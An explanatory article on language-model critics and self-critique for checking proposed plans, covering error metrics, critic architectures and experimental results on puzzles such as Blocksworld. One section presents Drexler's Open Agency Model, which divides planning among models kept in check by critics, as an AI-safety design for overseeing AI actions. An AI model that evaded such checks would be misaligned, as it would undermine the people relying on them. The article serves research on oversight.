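# Language-model critics and self-critique for finding flaws in proposed plans

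## What does a language-model critic do, and how is its work scored?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write replies to the text it receives. People use such models to draft plans, such as the steps a software agent will take, the design of an experiment, or a change to a program. A language-model critic is a model used to look for flaws in a plan, which here means any course of action that nobody has carried out yet. A flaw is a property of the plan that would make it miss its goal or do unwanted harm if someone carried it out. The critic's reply usually contains a list of objections and a verdict to approve or reject the plan.

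The person or model that wrote the plan is its author. In self-critique, the model that wrote the plan also criticises it. An independent critic is a different model from the author, works in a separate conversation, or both, so independence comes in degrees. A second copy of the author's model, in a new session where it can't see how the plan was developed, is independent in conversation only. It has the same training as the author and may well miss the same flaws.

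### A plan with one flaw

Suppose an online shop stores its customers' phone numbers exactly as the customers typed them, in one column of a database table, and wants them all in international format. It has no backup of the table. A model proposes this migration:

1. Add a new, empty column for the reformatted numbers.
2. Change the shop's software so that it writes every new or edited number to both columns.
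3. Copy the old numbers into the new column, converting each one and skipping any row that already has a new value.
4. Switch the software to read from the new column.
5. Stop writing to the old column and delete it.
6. Compare the new numbers with the originals and correct any that the conversion damaged.

Step 5 destroys the originals that step 6 needs. If the conversion gave a few thousand Belgian customers a Dutch country code, the shop would find out when the calls failed and would have no originals to restore. Moving the comparison to directly after the copy fixes the plan.

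A useful objection names step 5 and explains that it removes the only copy of the original numbers before anyone has checked the new ones, which also suggests the fix. A critic that approves the plan has missed the flaw, even if it suggests a clearer name for the new column. A critic raises a false alarm if it warns that step 3 will overwrite numbers that customers edit during the copy, because step 3 skips those rows. The warning still sounds competent, and somebody has to reread the plan to dismiss it. Rejecting the repaired plan would also be a false alarm.

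Such a migration would probably be written as a script, which, like the list above, is only a proposal until somebody runs it. Programmers normally submit changes for review as a "pull request", which *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) defines as a proposal to integrate code modifications into a codebase. Studies of code review are therefore evidence about critics of plans, with the advantage that tests can often settle whether the code was flawed. Research on automated planning uses a stricter definition. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that reaches the goal when executed from the starting state. Taken literally, this definition excludes flawed plans, although the paper also uses the term "invalid plans".

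### Separating the proposer from the evaluator

The case for making criticism a separate step comes partly from AI safety. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues argued that model-written critiques can help people judge work they cannot easily check. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler gave the critic a role in a larger design.

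Drexler proposed dividing planning and action among separate systems, as an alternative to a single powerful agent that holds its own goals, plans internally (perhaps uninterpretably) and then acts. Generative models produce many different plans on request, diverse critics help select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, under schedules and budgets. Most of the proposed plans are discarded. Because other components have to act on a plan, the model that proposes it must produce a readable description of it. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

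Drexler separates the roles but does not require models with different abilities, so the same large model could in principle fill every role. His argument therefore depends on the critics being "diverse" and "independent" in what they notice, which he does not measure. Assigning a model the role of critic does not make it good at the job, so the critics' error rates limit how safe the design can be.

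### Scoring the verdict

Those error rates come from plans whose status somebody already knows. Take 1,000 plans of which 100 are flawed, and a critic that rejects 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Critic rejects | Critic approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed flaws) | 100 |
| Sound plan | 180 (false alarms) | 720 (correct approvals) | 900 |
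| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of flawed plans that the critic catches, here 80 of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans that it rejects, 180 of 900, or 20%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are correct, 80 of 260, or 31%, so more than two-thirds of this fairly capable critic's rejections are mistakes. Only 20 of the 740 plans it approves are flawed, or 2.7%, down from 10% before the review.

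Precision depends on the base rate, the share of incoming plans that are flawed, as much as on the critic's recall and false-alarm rate. If half of the 1,000 plans were flawed, the same critic's flags would be right 80% of the time, but 20% of the plans it approved would be flawed. If only ten were flawed, it would raise 206 flags and eight would be right, just under 4%. *Refute-or-Promote (2026)* reports a similar case in practice: the data-transfer program curl permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reports of security holes, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

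The share of flawed work in a benchmark rarely matches the share in real work, and the difference can be large. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 code changes at three effort settings each. All 90 changes had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong. Across the nine combinations of model and effort setting, the reviewers rejected wrong changes 205 times out of 495 and correct ones 27 times out of 315, so 88% of their rejections were right. But by the researchers' count, only 16.7% of all test-passing changes to the same software fail stronger tests. At that base rate, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 49% of rejections would be right, and about 11% of the approved changes would still be wrong.

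A single number that does not move with the base rate is Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests. It is recall minus the false-alarm rate:

J = recall − false-alarm rate

For the critic in the table, J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. J ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect test and 0 is a test that flags sound and flawed items equally often (Weisstein, *Youden's J Statistic*). A critic that rejects every plan therefore has perfect recall but a J of 0. Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of sound plans approved. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks critics in the same order as J.

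Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to prefer J when the aim is to compare models by how often their output is bad. If a fraction x of the plans is flawed, the critic will flag a fraction

y = recall · x + false-alarm rate · (1 − x)

so a true difference between two authors appears in the flags multiplied by J. The critic above flags 26% of plans from an author with 10% flawed and 32% from an author with 20% flawed. The real gap is ten points, and it shows up as six.

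J is less obviously the right measure for deciding what to let through. Collot and colleagues compare two judges of 1,000 model responses, of which 83 break a safety rule. Judge A misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B misses 36 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. But choosing A means accepting 64 more false alarms to avoid 16 misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than four false alarms. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, pointed out that J implies a ratio of this kind, which is fixed by the base rate and may not match the decision maker's priorities. If 10% of plans are flawed, maximising J means treating one missed flaw as being as bad as nine false alarms. That ratio is probably too low for a migration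 that can destroy customer data, and far too high for a change to the colour of a button.

"False positive" can mean either of a critic's two errors, which makes error rates easy to misread when comparing fields. In Valmeekam and colleagues' planning experiments, a false positive is an invalid plan that the critic declares valid. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale (2026)*, it is a warning that matches no known vulnerability. A low false-positive rate therefore means that the critic misses few invalid plans in the planning paper, but that it raises few false alarms in the code paper. The meaning depends on whether the researchers treated correctness or defectiveness as the "positive" finding, and the research field only roughly predicts which they chose. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, study code but follow the planning usage, as does *From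 Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy (2026)*, on models that check answers to exam questions.

Studies also divide false positives by different totals. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development (2026)* divides them by the number of sound items, which would give 20% for the critic in the table. Some studies divide them by the number of flags and call the result the "false discovery rate", which would be 69% for the same critic.

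### Verdict, objection and repair

The two-by-two table covers only the critic's verdict. Suppose a critic rejects the migration plan because of the imaginary problem in step 3. This counts as a catch because the plan is flawed and the critic rejected it, but an author who follows the advice will rewrite step 3 and still delete the customers' numbers. Giving the right verdict, naming the right flaw, and producing a critique that leads to a better plan are separate abilities, and people often cite a study that measures one as evidence of another.

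*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether models that correctly reject faulty descriptions of computer circuits also identify the actual defect. Twelve models each judged 114 faulty modules, one at a time, and made 1,309 correct rejections. Two other language models, given the real defect, graded the stated reasons, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers named the actual defect in 94% of the correct rejections. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained only 41% of them. Two models rejected a module with a faulty reset signal but cited a legal piece of syntax as the defect and never mentioned the reset.

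The 94% may be slightly too high. A person checked every explanation that the graders had marked as a false claim, but Mahmud does not describe a check of all the explanations they had accepted, and both graders favoured explanations from their own model family. A model's verdict can also contradict its objection. Mahmud found 15 responses in which a model gave its verdict first, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion.

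Scoring objections also requires an answer key, and for real code the key is incomplete. Each pull request in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark has one known defect. They report how often a reviewer finds that defect and what share of its comments are useful in any way. Graders found 78.0% of the comments from the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist useful, but it detected 8.1% of the known defects. Both figures can be fair, because a reviewer can make sensible comments about edge cases and style while missing the defect that will break the program. Scores also depend on whether a study counts plans or comments. A critic that raises eleven baseless objections along with its correct one about step 5 has perfect recall on the migration, but its precision, counted by objection, is one in twelve.

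Measuring repair requires a different experiment, which compares the final result with and without the critic. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review (2026)* does this on 116 programming tasks. It counts fixes, where the author's program fails without review and passes after it, and regressions, where a working program fails after review. The net benefit is the number of fixes minus the number of regressions, and it can be negative if the critic raises many false alarms and the author acts on them.

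A plan that improves after criticism may not have improved because of it, since revising also gives the model a second try. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using GPT-4 and 100 graph-colouring puzzles, in which neighbouring points must receive different colours. GPT-4 solved 16 puzzles in one attempt. It solved 37 with up to 15 rounds of feedback that named the first error, provided by a sound verifier, a program that checks solutions against exact rules and never approves an invalid one. It solved 40 when the researchers instead repeated the original question up to 15 times without feedback and let the verifier pick out any correct answer. The gain came from more guesses and a reliable check, at least for that model on that kind of puzzle.

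The same confusion can arise with the migration plan. If the critic rejects the plan without giving a reason, the author may well put the comparison before the deletion when writing a new one. A study that scored only the final plan would then credit the critic with finding a flaw it never mentioned.

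## How are critics built into systems that plan before they act?

A critic only produces text, so the program around it decides what the critic reads, whether execution waits for its verdict, and what happens after a rejection. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, can consult a critic once about a whole plan, again after each revision, before every action, or only after a failed attempt. Every review takes at least one more call to a model.

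| Arrangement | What the critic reads | Can its verdict stop an action? | What ends the process | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review of the whole plan | The task and the plan | Yes, if the plan needs approval to run | The verdict | 1 |
| Refinement loop | The task and the latest draft | Only if the program holds back unapproved plans | Approval, or a limit on rounds | 2 per round |
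| Review of every action | The history so far and the proposed action | Yes | The agent submits its work or runs out of calls | 1 per proposal |
| Alternatives prepared before each action | The current situation and the chosen action | No | The task is done, or the agent reaches a limit | 1 per alternative, plus checks afterwards |
| Reflection after a failed attempt | The whole attempt and its score | No, the actions have already happened | A passing attempt, or a limit on attempts | 1 per failure, plus a new attempt |
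| Loop with a sound verifier | The plan, in a form the verifier can process | Yes | The verifier accepts, or the program gives up | 1 per new plan |

### One review before the work starts

In the simplest arrangement, the critic reviews the plan once before it is executed. For the phone-number migration, the program would send the critic the task and the six steps while the old column still existed. If the critic approved, the program would run the script. Otherwise, it would pass the objections to the author or to a person.

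Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (January 2026) announced a critic for Jules, the company's coding agent. Before Jules executes any code, a second agent critiques and refines every plan that will run without human approval. Google states that the critic reduced task failure rates by 9.5% and made planning slightly slower.

The 9.5% is Google's own figure, and Google does not report the original failure rate, what the tasks were, how many there were, which model served as critic, or what counted as a failure. It is also unclear whether 9.5% is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. If 20% of tasks failed before, a relative reduction would leave 18.1% failing, while a drop in percentage points would leave 10.5%. The relative reading seems more natural, and it makes the effect fairly modest.

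Because this critic also rewrites plans, some of the gain may come from a second try at planning, as in the graph-colouring experiment. Google doesn't say whether the critic can reject a plan outright, which matters a lot when no person will review the plan.

### The refinement loop

In a refinement loop, the objections go back to the author and the critic reviews the new version:

```
plan = author(task)
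history = empty list

repeat up to max_rounds times:
    objections, verdict = critic(task, plan)
    if verdict is "approve":
        return plan, "approved"
    add (plan, objections) to history
    plan = author(task, history)

return plan, "not approved"
```

A plan approved on its first review takes two calls, one to write it and one to review it. A plan that reaches a limit of four rounds without approval takes nine. Its final version is unreviewed because the planner wrote it after the last critique. A cautiously designed program would send that version, labeled "not approved", to a person instead of running it.

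*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model to write, criticise and revise, with a different prompt for each job and no extra training. The critic's prompt contains the task, the latest draft and some examples of good feedback, which should point to a specific passage and suggest a change. The reviser receives all earlier drafts and critiques but the critic does not, so the model reviews its own draft in something close to a fresh session. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stopping signal or after at most four rounds. The last draft then becomes the output, whether or not the critic has approved it.

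These results come from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and none of the seven tasks was planning in the sense used here. GPT-4's success rate rose from 27.3% to 36.0% at making programs faster, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on mathematics problems. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to the critic's failure to recognise errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. The gain was more than five percentage points when an outside source could identify wrong answers.

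The gains shrank over successive rounds. Averaged over the three models, the score for making programs faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, and the next two rounds together added 1.8 points.

A critic that objects too often may lead the planner to replace a sound plan with a flawed one. Stechly and colleagues observed this with GPT-4, which performed worse on almost all of their tasks when it criticised its own answers.

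### Reviewing every action

A plan that looked sound at the start can fail later because the agent has lost track of the situation. Some systems therefore have a critic review each action proposed by the model, which is called the actor. The program executes the action if the critic approves it. Otherwise, the actor receives the reason for the rejection and has to propose something else.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, evaluated this arrangement on 50 tasks they wrote in plain English, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and placing hospital patients. Each task had a hidden formal model that checked every action. A single impossible action, such as loading a package onto a truck that is somewhere else, ended the attempt. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to report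 that.

The baseline was ReAct, an agent that alternates between a written reasoning step and one tool call. The researchers added a critic, a separate call to the same model. The critic received the same history as the agent and could not look up the current state.

The critic did not help any of the four models. These are the results on the 40 solvable tasks:

| Model | Solved without critic | Solved with critic |
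|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 10.0% |

Impossible actions ended 66% of the attempts with the critic and 67% without it, so the critic prevented almost none of the failures it was meant to prevent. It also slowed the actor down, because every rejected proposal used up part of a limited number of calls. The share of attempts that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%. The system also used 1.8 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On the unsolvable tasks, ReAct correctly gave up in five of 40 attempts, while the version with a critic never did.

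None of the differences in success is statistically significant. The researchers ran each combination once, and a difference had to be at least 22.5 points to be significant after their correction for multiple comparisons. The models are also old, and the researchers deliberately chose ones not trained for long reasoning, so a current model might be a better critic.

The critic's instructions may have been part of the problem. The critic was supposed to judge whether a move was safe and valid, but the rest of its instructions dealt mostly with repeated actions. One instruction was to reject a repeat only if the earlier try had broken a rule of the task, for example by failing a precondition. But a failed precondition ended the attempt, so there could be no repeat to reject.

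Even with a better prompt, the critic would still depend on the actor's record of events. The actors checked the current state before only about 7% of their actions, so that record was often out of date. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a sound validator that intercepts impossible actions before they take effect, but they did not test whether agents would recover after an interception.

They also found that GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the tasks when it reasoned step by step and wrote out a complete plan in advance, compared with 40% when it acted as it went along. An acting agent could have looked up the task, written the same full plan and carried it out within the limit on calls. For tasks like these, where nothing unexpected happens, reviewing a whole plan seems better than judging single moves.

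*Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a milder form of criticism before each action. Its agent splits a web task into subtasks and chooses an action. The program then prompts the model for what the next action should be if that choice is wrong. The model doesn't have to explain what could go wrong, and the agent still runs its first choice, keeping the alternatives as backups.

After the action, another call judges whether the result serves the subtask. If it doesn't, the agent returns to an earlier page and tries an alternative. For instance, an agent looking for a picture frame bought in November opens one of three November orders and keeps the other two as alternatives.

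With GPT-4, this agent completed 23.5% of 812 web tasks. An agent that searched through possible actions without the follow-up question completed 22.7%, a difference of six or seven tasks, and one that simply worked through its plan completed 19.8%. The first two agents differed more clearly in how often they replanned. This agent rewrote its plan 0.64 times per task, while the search agent did so 1.16 times.

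Wang and colleagues list the number of model calls as a limitation. Their published procedure makes roughly five calls for each action, not counting any alternatives. It must also be able to go back, which is usually possible on a website. In the migration, trying an alternative to step 5 doesn't help once step 5 has deleted the column.

### Learning from a failed attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) moves the criticism to the end of each attempt. An actor makes a complete attempt, and an evaluator, which may be a set of tests, a simple rule or another model, scores it. After a failure, a further model call takes the attempt, its score and any earlier lessons, and produces a short lesson about what to do differently. The program then resets the environment and starts again with the latest lessons, usually one to three, in the prompt.

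This makes Reflexion unsuitable for a first run on the shop's real database, but it could work well in a rehearsal on a copy of the table. The agent would reach step 6, find no originals to compare, and have a clear lesson for its next plan.

How much written reflection helps depends on the evaluator it is paired with. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with Reflexion, which combines written reflection with tests the model writes itself. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and kept the reflection, the score fell to 52%, because the model could not determine when its program was already correct and kept editing it. With the tests but no reflection, the score was 60%, the same as in one attempt. Eight points is only four problems here, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

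Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had to adapt Reflexion because their test allowed no second attempt after an impossible action. Their version wrote lessons only after malformed commands, and it never outperformed plain ReAct.

A newer experiment separates the value of planning from the value of criticism afterwards. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 messy data files to prepare for analysis. The files contained known traps, such as mixed units or missing sources, which the agent was supposed to report. The researchers compared the plain agent with a version that works in four stages:

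1. **Plan:** a model reads the task once and lists the goals, the likely input files and the points that the answer should cover.
2. **Run:** the agent does the work, with permission to depart from this list if the data contradict it.
3. **Verify:** a model reviews the finished answer, and a separate program checks the format of the files. A failed format check overrides the model's opinion.
4. **Resolve:** the system sends corrections back for another run, or refers the case to a person.

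The mean score rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and the share of traps that the agent reported rose from 74% to 90%, while token use rose by about a third. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of the gain in score to the planning stage, 48% to more forgiving handling of badly wrapped answers, and only 6% to the retry after self-critique. Cases that got worse subtracted 10%.

The retry's small share fits the Reflexion result, because Verify had little information beyond the answer and the format check. The percentages are rough, because the researchers derived them from records of the runs instead of removing one stage at a time. They could re-score only about 30% of the failed submissions behind the second figure, and they put its possible range at 14% to 71%. The planning stage's share is not evidence for plan critics, since that stage gives the agent advice before the work starts and nobody reviews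 a plan. Two weaker models gained nothing from the four stages.

### Adding a sound verifier

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop in which a language model suggests a plan and external critics each check a different aspect of it. Their objections go back to the model, which suggests another plan. Approval does not depend on a language model's judgment. Some of the critics are sound verifiers that work from a formal description of the available actions, their preconditions and their effects. The model can also translate its plans into the notation the critics need and help people write the formal description.

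Unlike the other arrangements, this design guarantees that every plan it outputs is valid according to the formal description, as long as no plan can leave the loop until every sound critic has accepted it. It doesn't guarantee that it will output a plan, because the model still has to propose a valid one. The verifiers are ordinary programs that don't call the model, so the number of model calls depends mainly on how many plans the model has to propose.

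Kambhampati and colleagues argued for this design on the grounds that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Their evidence was that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. That figure is now out of date, but the verifier's guarantee doesn't depend on it. A model that writes better plans needs fewer rounds of revision, and the verifier still catches the invalid plans that remain.

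Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that writing the verifier can take substantial work, and that replacing it with a simulator only means that somebody has to write the simulator. For the migration, the formal description would have to state which columns each step reads, writes and deletes. A verifier with those rules would reject the original plan every time, because step 6 reads a column that step 5 has deleted. It would accept the repaired plan even if the conversion in step 3 gave every Belgian customer a Dutch country code, unless somebody had also written a rule about country codes.

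## Can a model find the flaws in its own plan?

Planning puzzles are a good place to test self-critique, because a sound verifier can settle whether any plan is valid. Much of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand that can hold one block at a time rearranges blocks on a table. It has four actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can perform it, and effects, which change the state:

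| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y | X is on Y; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y |

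A plan is valid if the preconditions of every action hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

### Checking a plan step by step

Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, and the blue block and a yellow block are on the table. The goal is to have blue on yellow. A model proposes four actions:

| Step | Action | Do the preconditions hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack red from blue | Yes | The hand holds red; nothing is on blue or yellow |
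| 2 | Stack red on yellow | Yes | Red is on yellow; nothing is on blue; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up blue | Yes | The hand holds blue; red is still on yellow |
| 4 | Stack blue on yellow | No, red is on yellow | The plan fails |

Putting the red block on the table in step 2 would fix the plan. Each check is easy as long as the last column is right. A critic that checks step 4 against the starting position will find nothing on the yellow block and wrongly approve the plan. A critic that overlooks step 1 will treat the red block as still on top of the blue one and object to step 3, so it will reject the flawed plan for a false reason.

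Stechly and colleagues published a run in which GPT-4 made both kinds of mistake. The goal was to stack the red block on the orange one, blue on red, and yellow on blue. GPT-4's first plan put blue on red and later tried to pick up red from underneath it. As critic, GPT-4 rejected this plan, but the only flaw it claimed to find was that the blue block was on top of the yellow one. Two plans later, it approved a plan that could be carried out but ended with only one of the three goal conditions met.

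### GPT-4 as planner and critic

Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, then critique and revise them for up to 15 rounds. VAL, a sound verifier, checked the final plans. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in a single attempt, 55 with its own critiques, and 88 with VAL as the critic instead.

In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, self-critique did better than no critique but worse than VAL. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, accurately describe this result as a modest improvement. Valmeekam and colleagues write in their abstract that self-critique "appears to diminish plan generation performance", but in their main text they acknowledge the gain and add that the extra attempts may account for some of it.

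The critic's verdicts on the 100 final plans look poor:

| | GPT-4 rejects | GPT-4 approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| Sound plan | 1 | 54 | 55 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Recall is 16% and the false-alarm rate is 2%, so J, the difference between them, is 0.14. Of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved, 41% were flawed, which is the error rate that anyone using the loop's output would face.

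The recall figure is less fair to the critic. A run ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the table includes every flaw it missed but leaves out most of the flaws it caught, because those led to a new plan. The runs averaged 3.48 rounds, so GPT-4 also rejected about 250 earlier plans that the table doesn't count.

Stechly and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4 judge 500 separate Blocksworld plans, a mix of sound plans, plans with planted errors, random plans and GPT-4's own. It accepted 64 of the 345 flawed plans (19%) and rejected 24 of the 155 sound ones (15%), for a J of 0.66. These counts are approximate, because they work out to 82% accuracy, whereas the paper gives 72%. Still, GPT-4 was evidently a much better judge of Blocksworld plans than the loop's final verdicts suggest.

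### Verdicts, explanations and revisions

Stechly and colleagues ran the same loop on other puzzles. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. They also used graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but misleading names, so picking up a block becomes "attack" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". A program that follows the rules can solve both versions equally easily.

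| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier names the first error | 15 guesses, sound verifier picks | Flaws GPT-4 missed | GPT-4's false alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 10% | 21% | 0.69 |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 7% | 96% | −0.02 |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 19% | 15% | 0.66 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 1% | 97% | 0.02 |

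In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost all answers, correct and incorrect alike. This made its verdicts useless, and the loop discarded correct answers until it ran out of rounds. The Mystery Blocksworld result also suggests that GPT-4 relied more on what it knew about blocks and hands than on the rules in its prompt.

The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because the critic has the highest J in the table but the loop still lowered the score. One reason may be that most of the test expressions were correct, random or deliberately damaged. GPT-4 correctly judged 83% to 96% of the random and damaged expressions but only 71% of those it had written itself. Natural mistakes are probably harder to notice than planted ones. A model may also be worse at noticing its own mistakes, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls the self-correction blind spot.

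The prompt also mattered. The standard one asked GPT-4 for the expression's value and a verdict, with no working. When Stechly and colleagues told it to reason step by step before giving its verdict, it missed only 0.2% of the wrong expressions and rejected 4% of the correct ones. The loop then solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%, not far below the 38% it solved with a sound verifier. The same change made little difference on other tasks. The share of problems solved fell to 0% in graph colouring and from 55% to 53% in Blocksworld, and rose from 0% to 5% in Mystery Blocksworld.

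GPT-4 was much better at judging whether a plan was flawed than at explaining why. In a separate test on the 500 Blocksworld plans, it had to name the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, or the goals that the plan failed to reach. It rejected 296 of the 345 flawed plans but identified the fault in only 24. Of its own 40 plans that contained an impossible action, it rejected 25 and explained none correctly. The newer models in Mahmud's circuit tests usually named the real defect, so this weakness may be partly due to GPT-4's age.

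Stechly and colleagues replaced the critic with a sound verifier and varied how much it revealed, to test whether the planner uses a good explanation. They conclude that the amount of feedback makes very little difference. That holds for graph colouring, where GPT-4 solved 38% of problems when told only that its answer was wrong and 37% when told the first error, but not for Blocksworld, where it solved 60% and 87%. Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller gap on 50 Blocksworld problems, 74% against 86%. Knowing what went wrong seems to help the planner, at least in Blocksworld.

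As in graph colouring, repeated guessing did as well as detailed feedback in Mystery Blocksworld, and 25 guesses were enough to match it in Game of 24. But in Blocksworld, 25 guesses reached only 72%, 15 points below the loop in which the verifier reported the first error. Guessing takes less compute because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure, but it depends on the verifier. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers instead of using a verifier, Blocksworld accuracy rose only from 40% to 42%. They therefore favour designs such as LLM-Modulo, in which sound verifiers determine whether a plan is accepted.

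### Self-correction outside planning

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a similar pattern on ordinary reasoning questions. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, then used the review to answer again. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems and from 82% to 80% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, mainly because it changed correct answers to wrong ones.

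Huang and colleagues traced some of the gains reported in earlier studies to the rule for stopping. In those experiments, including some with Reflexion, the program stopped asking for revisions once the answer matched the answer key. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But the rule prevents the model from changing a correct answer, and it requires an answer key, which nobody has in practice. Stechly and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions make it especially easy to score well this way, since a model that doesn't repeat itself will reach the right option by elimination.

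Some of the damage came from leading prompts. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was told to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. GPT-4 Turbo was given a more neutral instruction, to verify whether its answer was correct. After two rounds, its score had fallen by half a percentage point, or one question, on each set of 200 questions, so self-correction didn't help it but did little harm. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, lost at least 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems with every prompt tested.

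A weak first prompt can make self-critique look better than it is. One Self-Refine task was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The original instructions did not make clear that every concept had to appear, but the feedback prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved this requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first answer and 75.1% after self-correction.

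### A critic that writes out every state

In December 2025, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published much better results, obtained with models from October 2024. Their algorithm is an ordinary refinement loop, with one model as both planner and critic and at most ten rounds of criticism. Both roles receive the rules in PDDL, a formal notation for planning. The planner usually also sees 16 solved examples, and the critic does not see the earlier attempts. VAL scores the last plan but is not part of the loop.

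The critic's instructions are unusually strict. For every action, it must take the preconditions from the rules, check whether they are met, and write down the resulting state. It must then conclude that the plan is correct, that it is wrong, or that it does not reach the goal. This amounts to filling in the four-step table above, row by row. In some runs, the critic does this five times and the majority verdict is used.

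These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column shows the gain from self-critique as a share of the gain when VAL provided the feedback. That share was 31% for GPT-4 in Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | VAL as critic | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks (five votes) | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
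| Mystery Blocksworld (five votes) | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% | All |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot uses keys to get through rooms. On Hard Logistics, Gemini failed on 61% of the problems even with VAL as the critic, which shows how much depends on the planner.

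Other large models also improved. On problems with three to five blocks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, gained nothing in Blocksworld and only a little in Logistics. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that larger and more capable models are better at improving their own plans. This is plausible, but they tested only one small model.

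The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, in tests on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, to find out which ones mattered. Gemini's first plans were correct about 56% of the time in every version.

| Critic | Solved at the end | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, eight example checks, five votes | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| The same with two votes | 84.5% | 12.2 |
| The same without voting | 79.7% | 6.3 |
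| Full instructions, no example checks | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Rules also removed | 74.4% | 5.8 |
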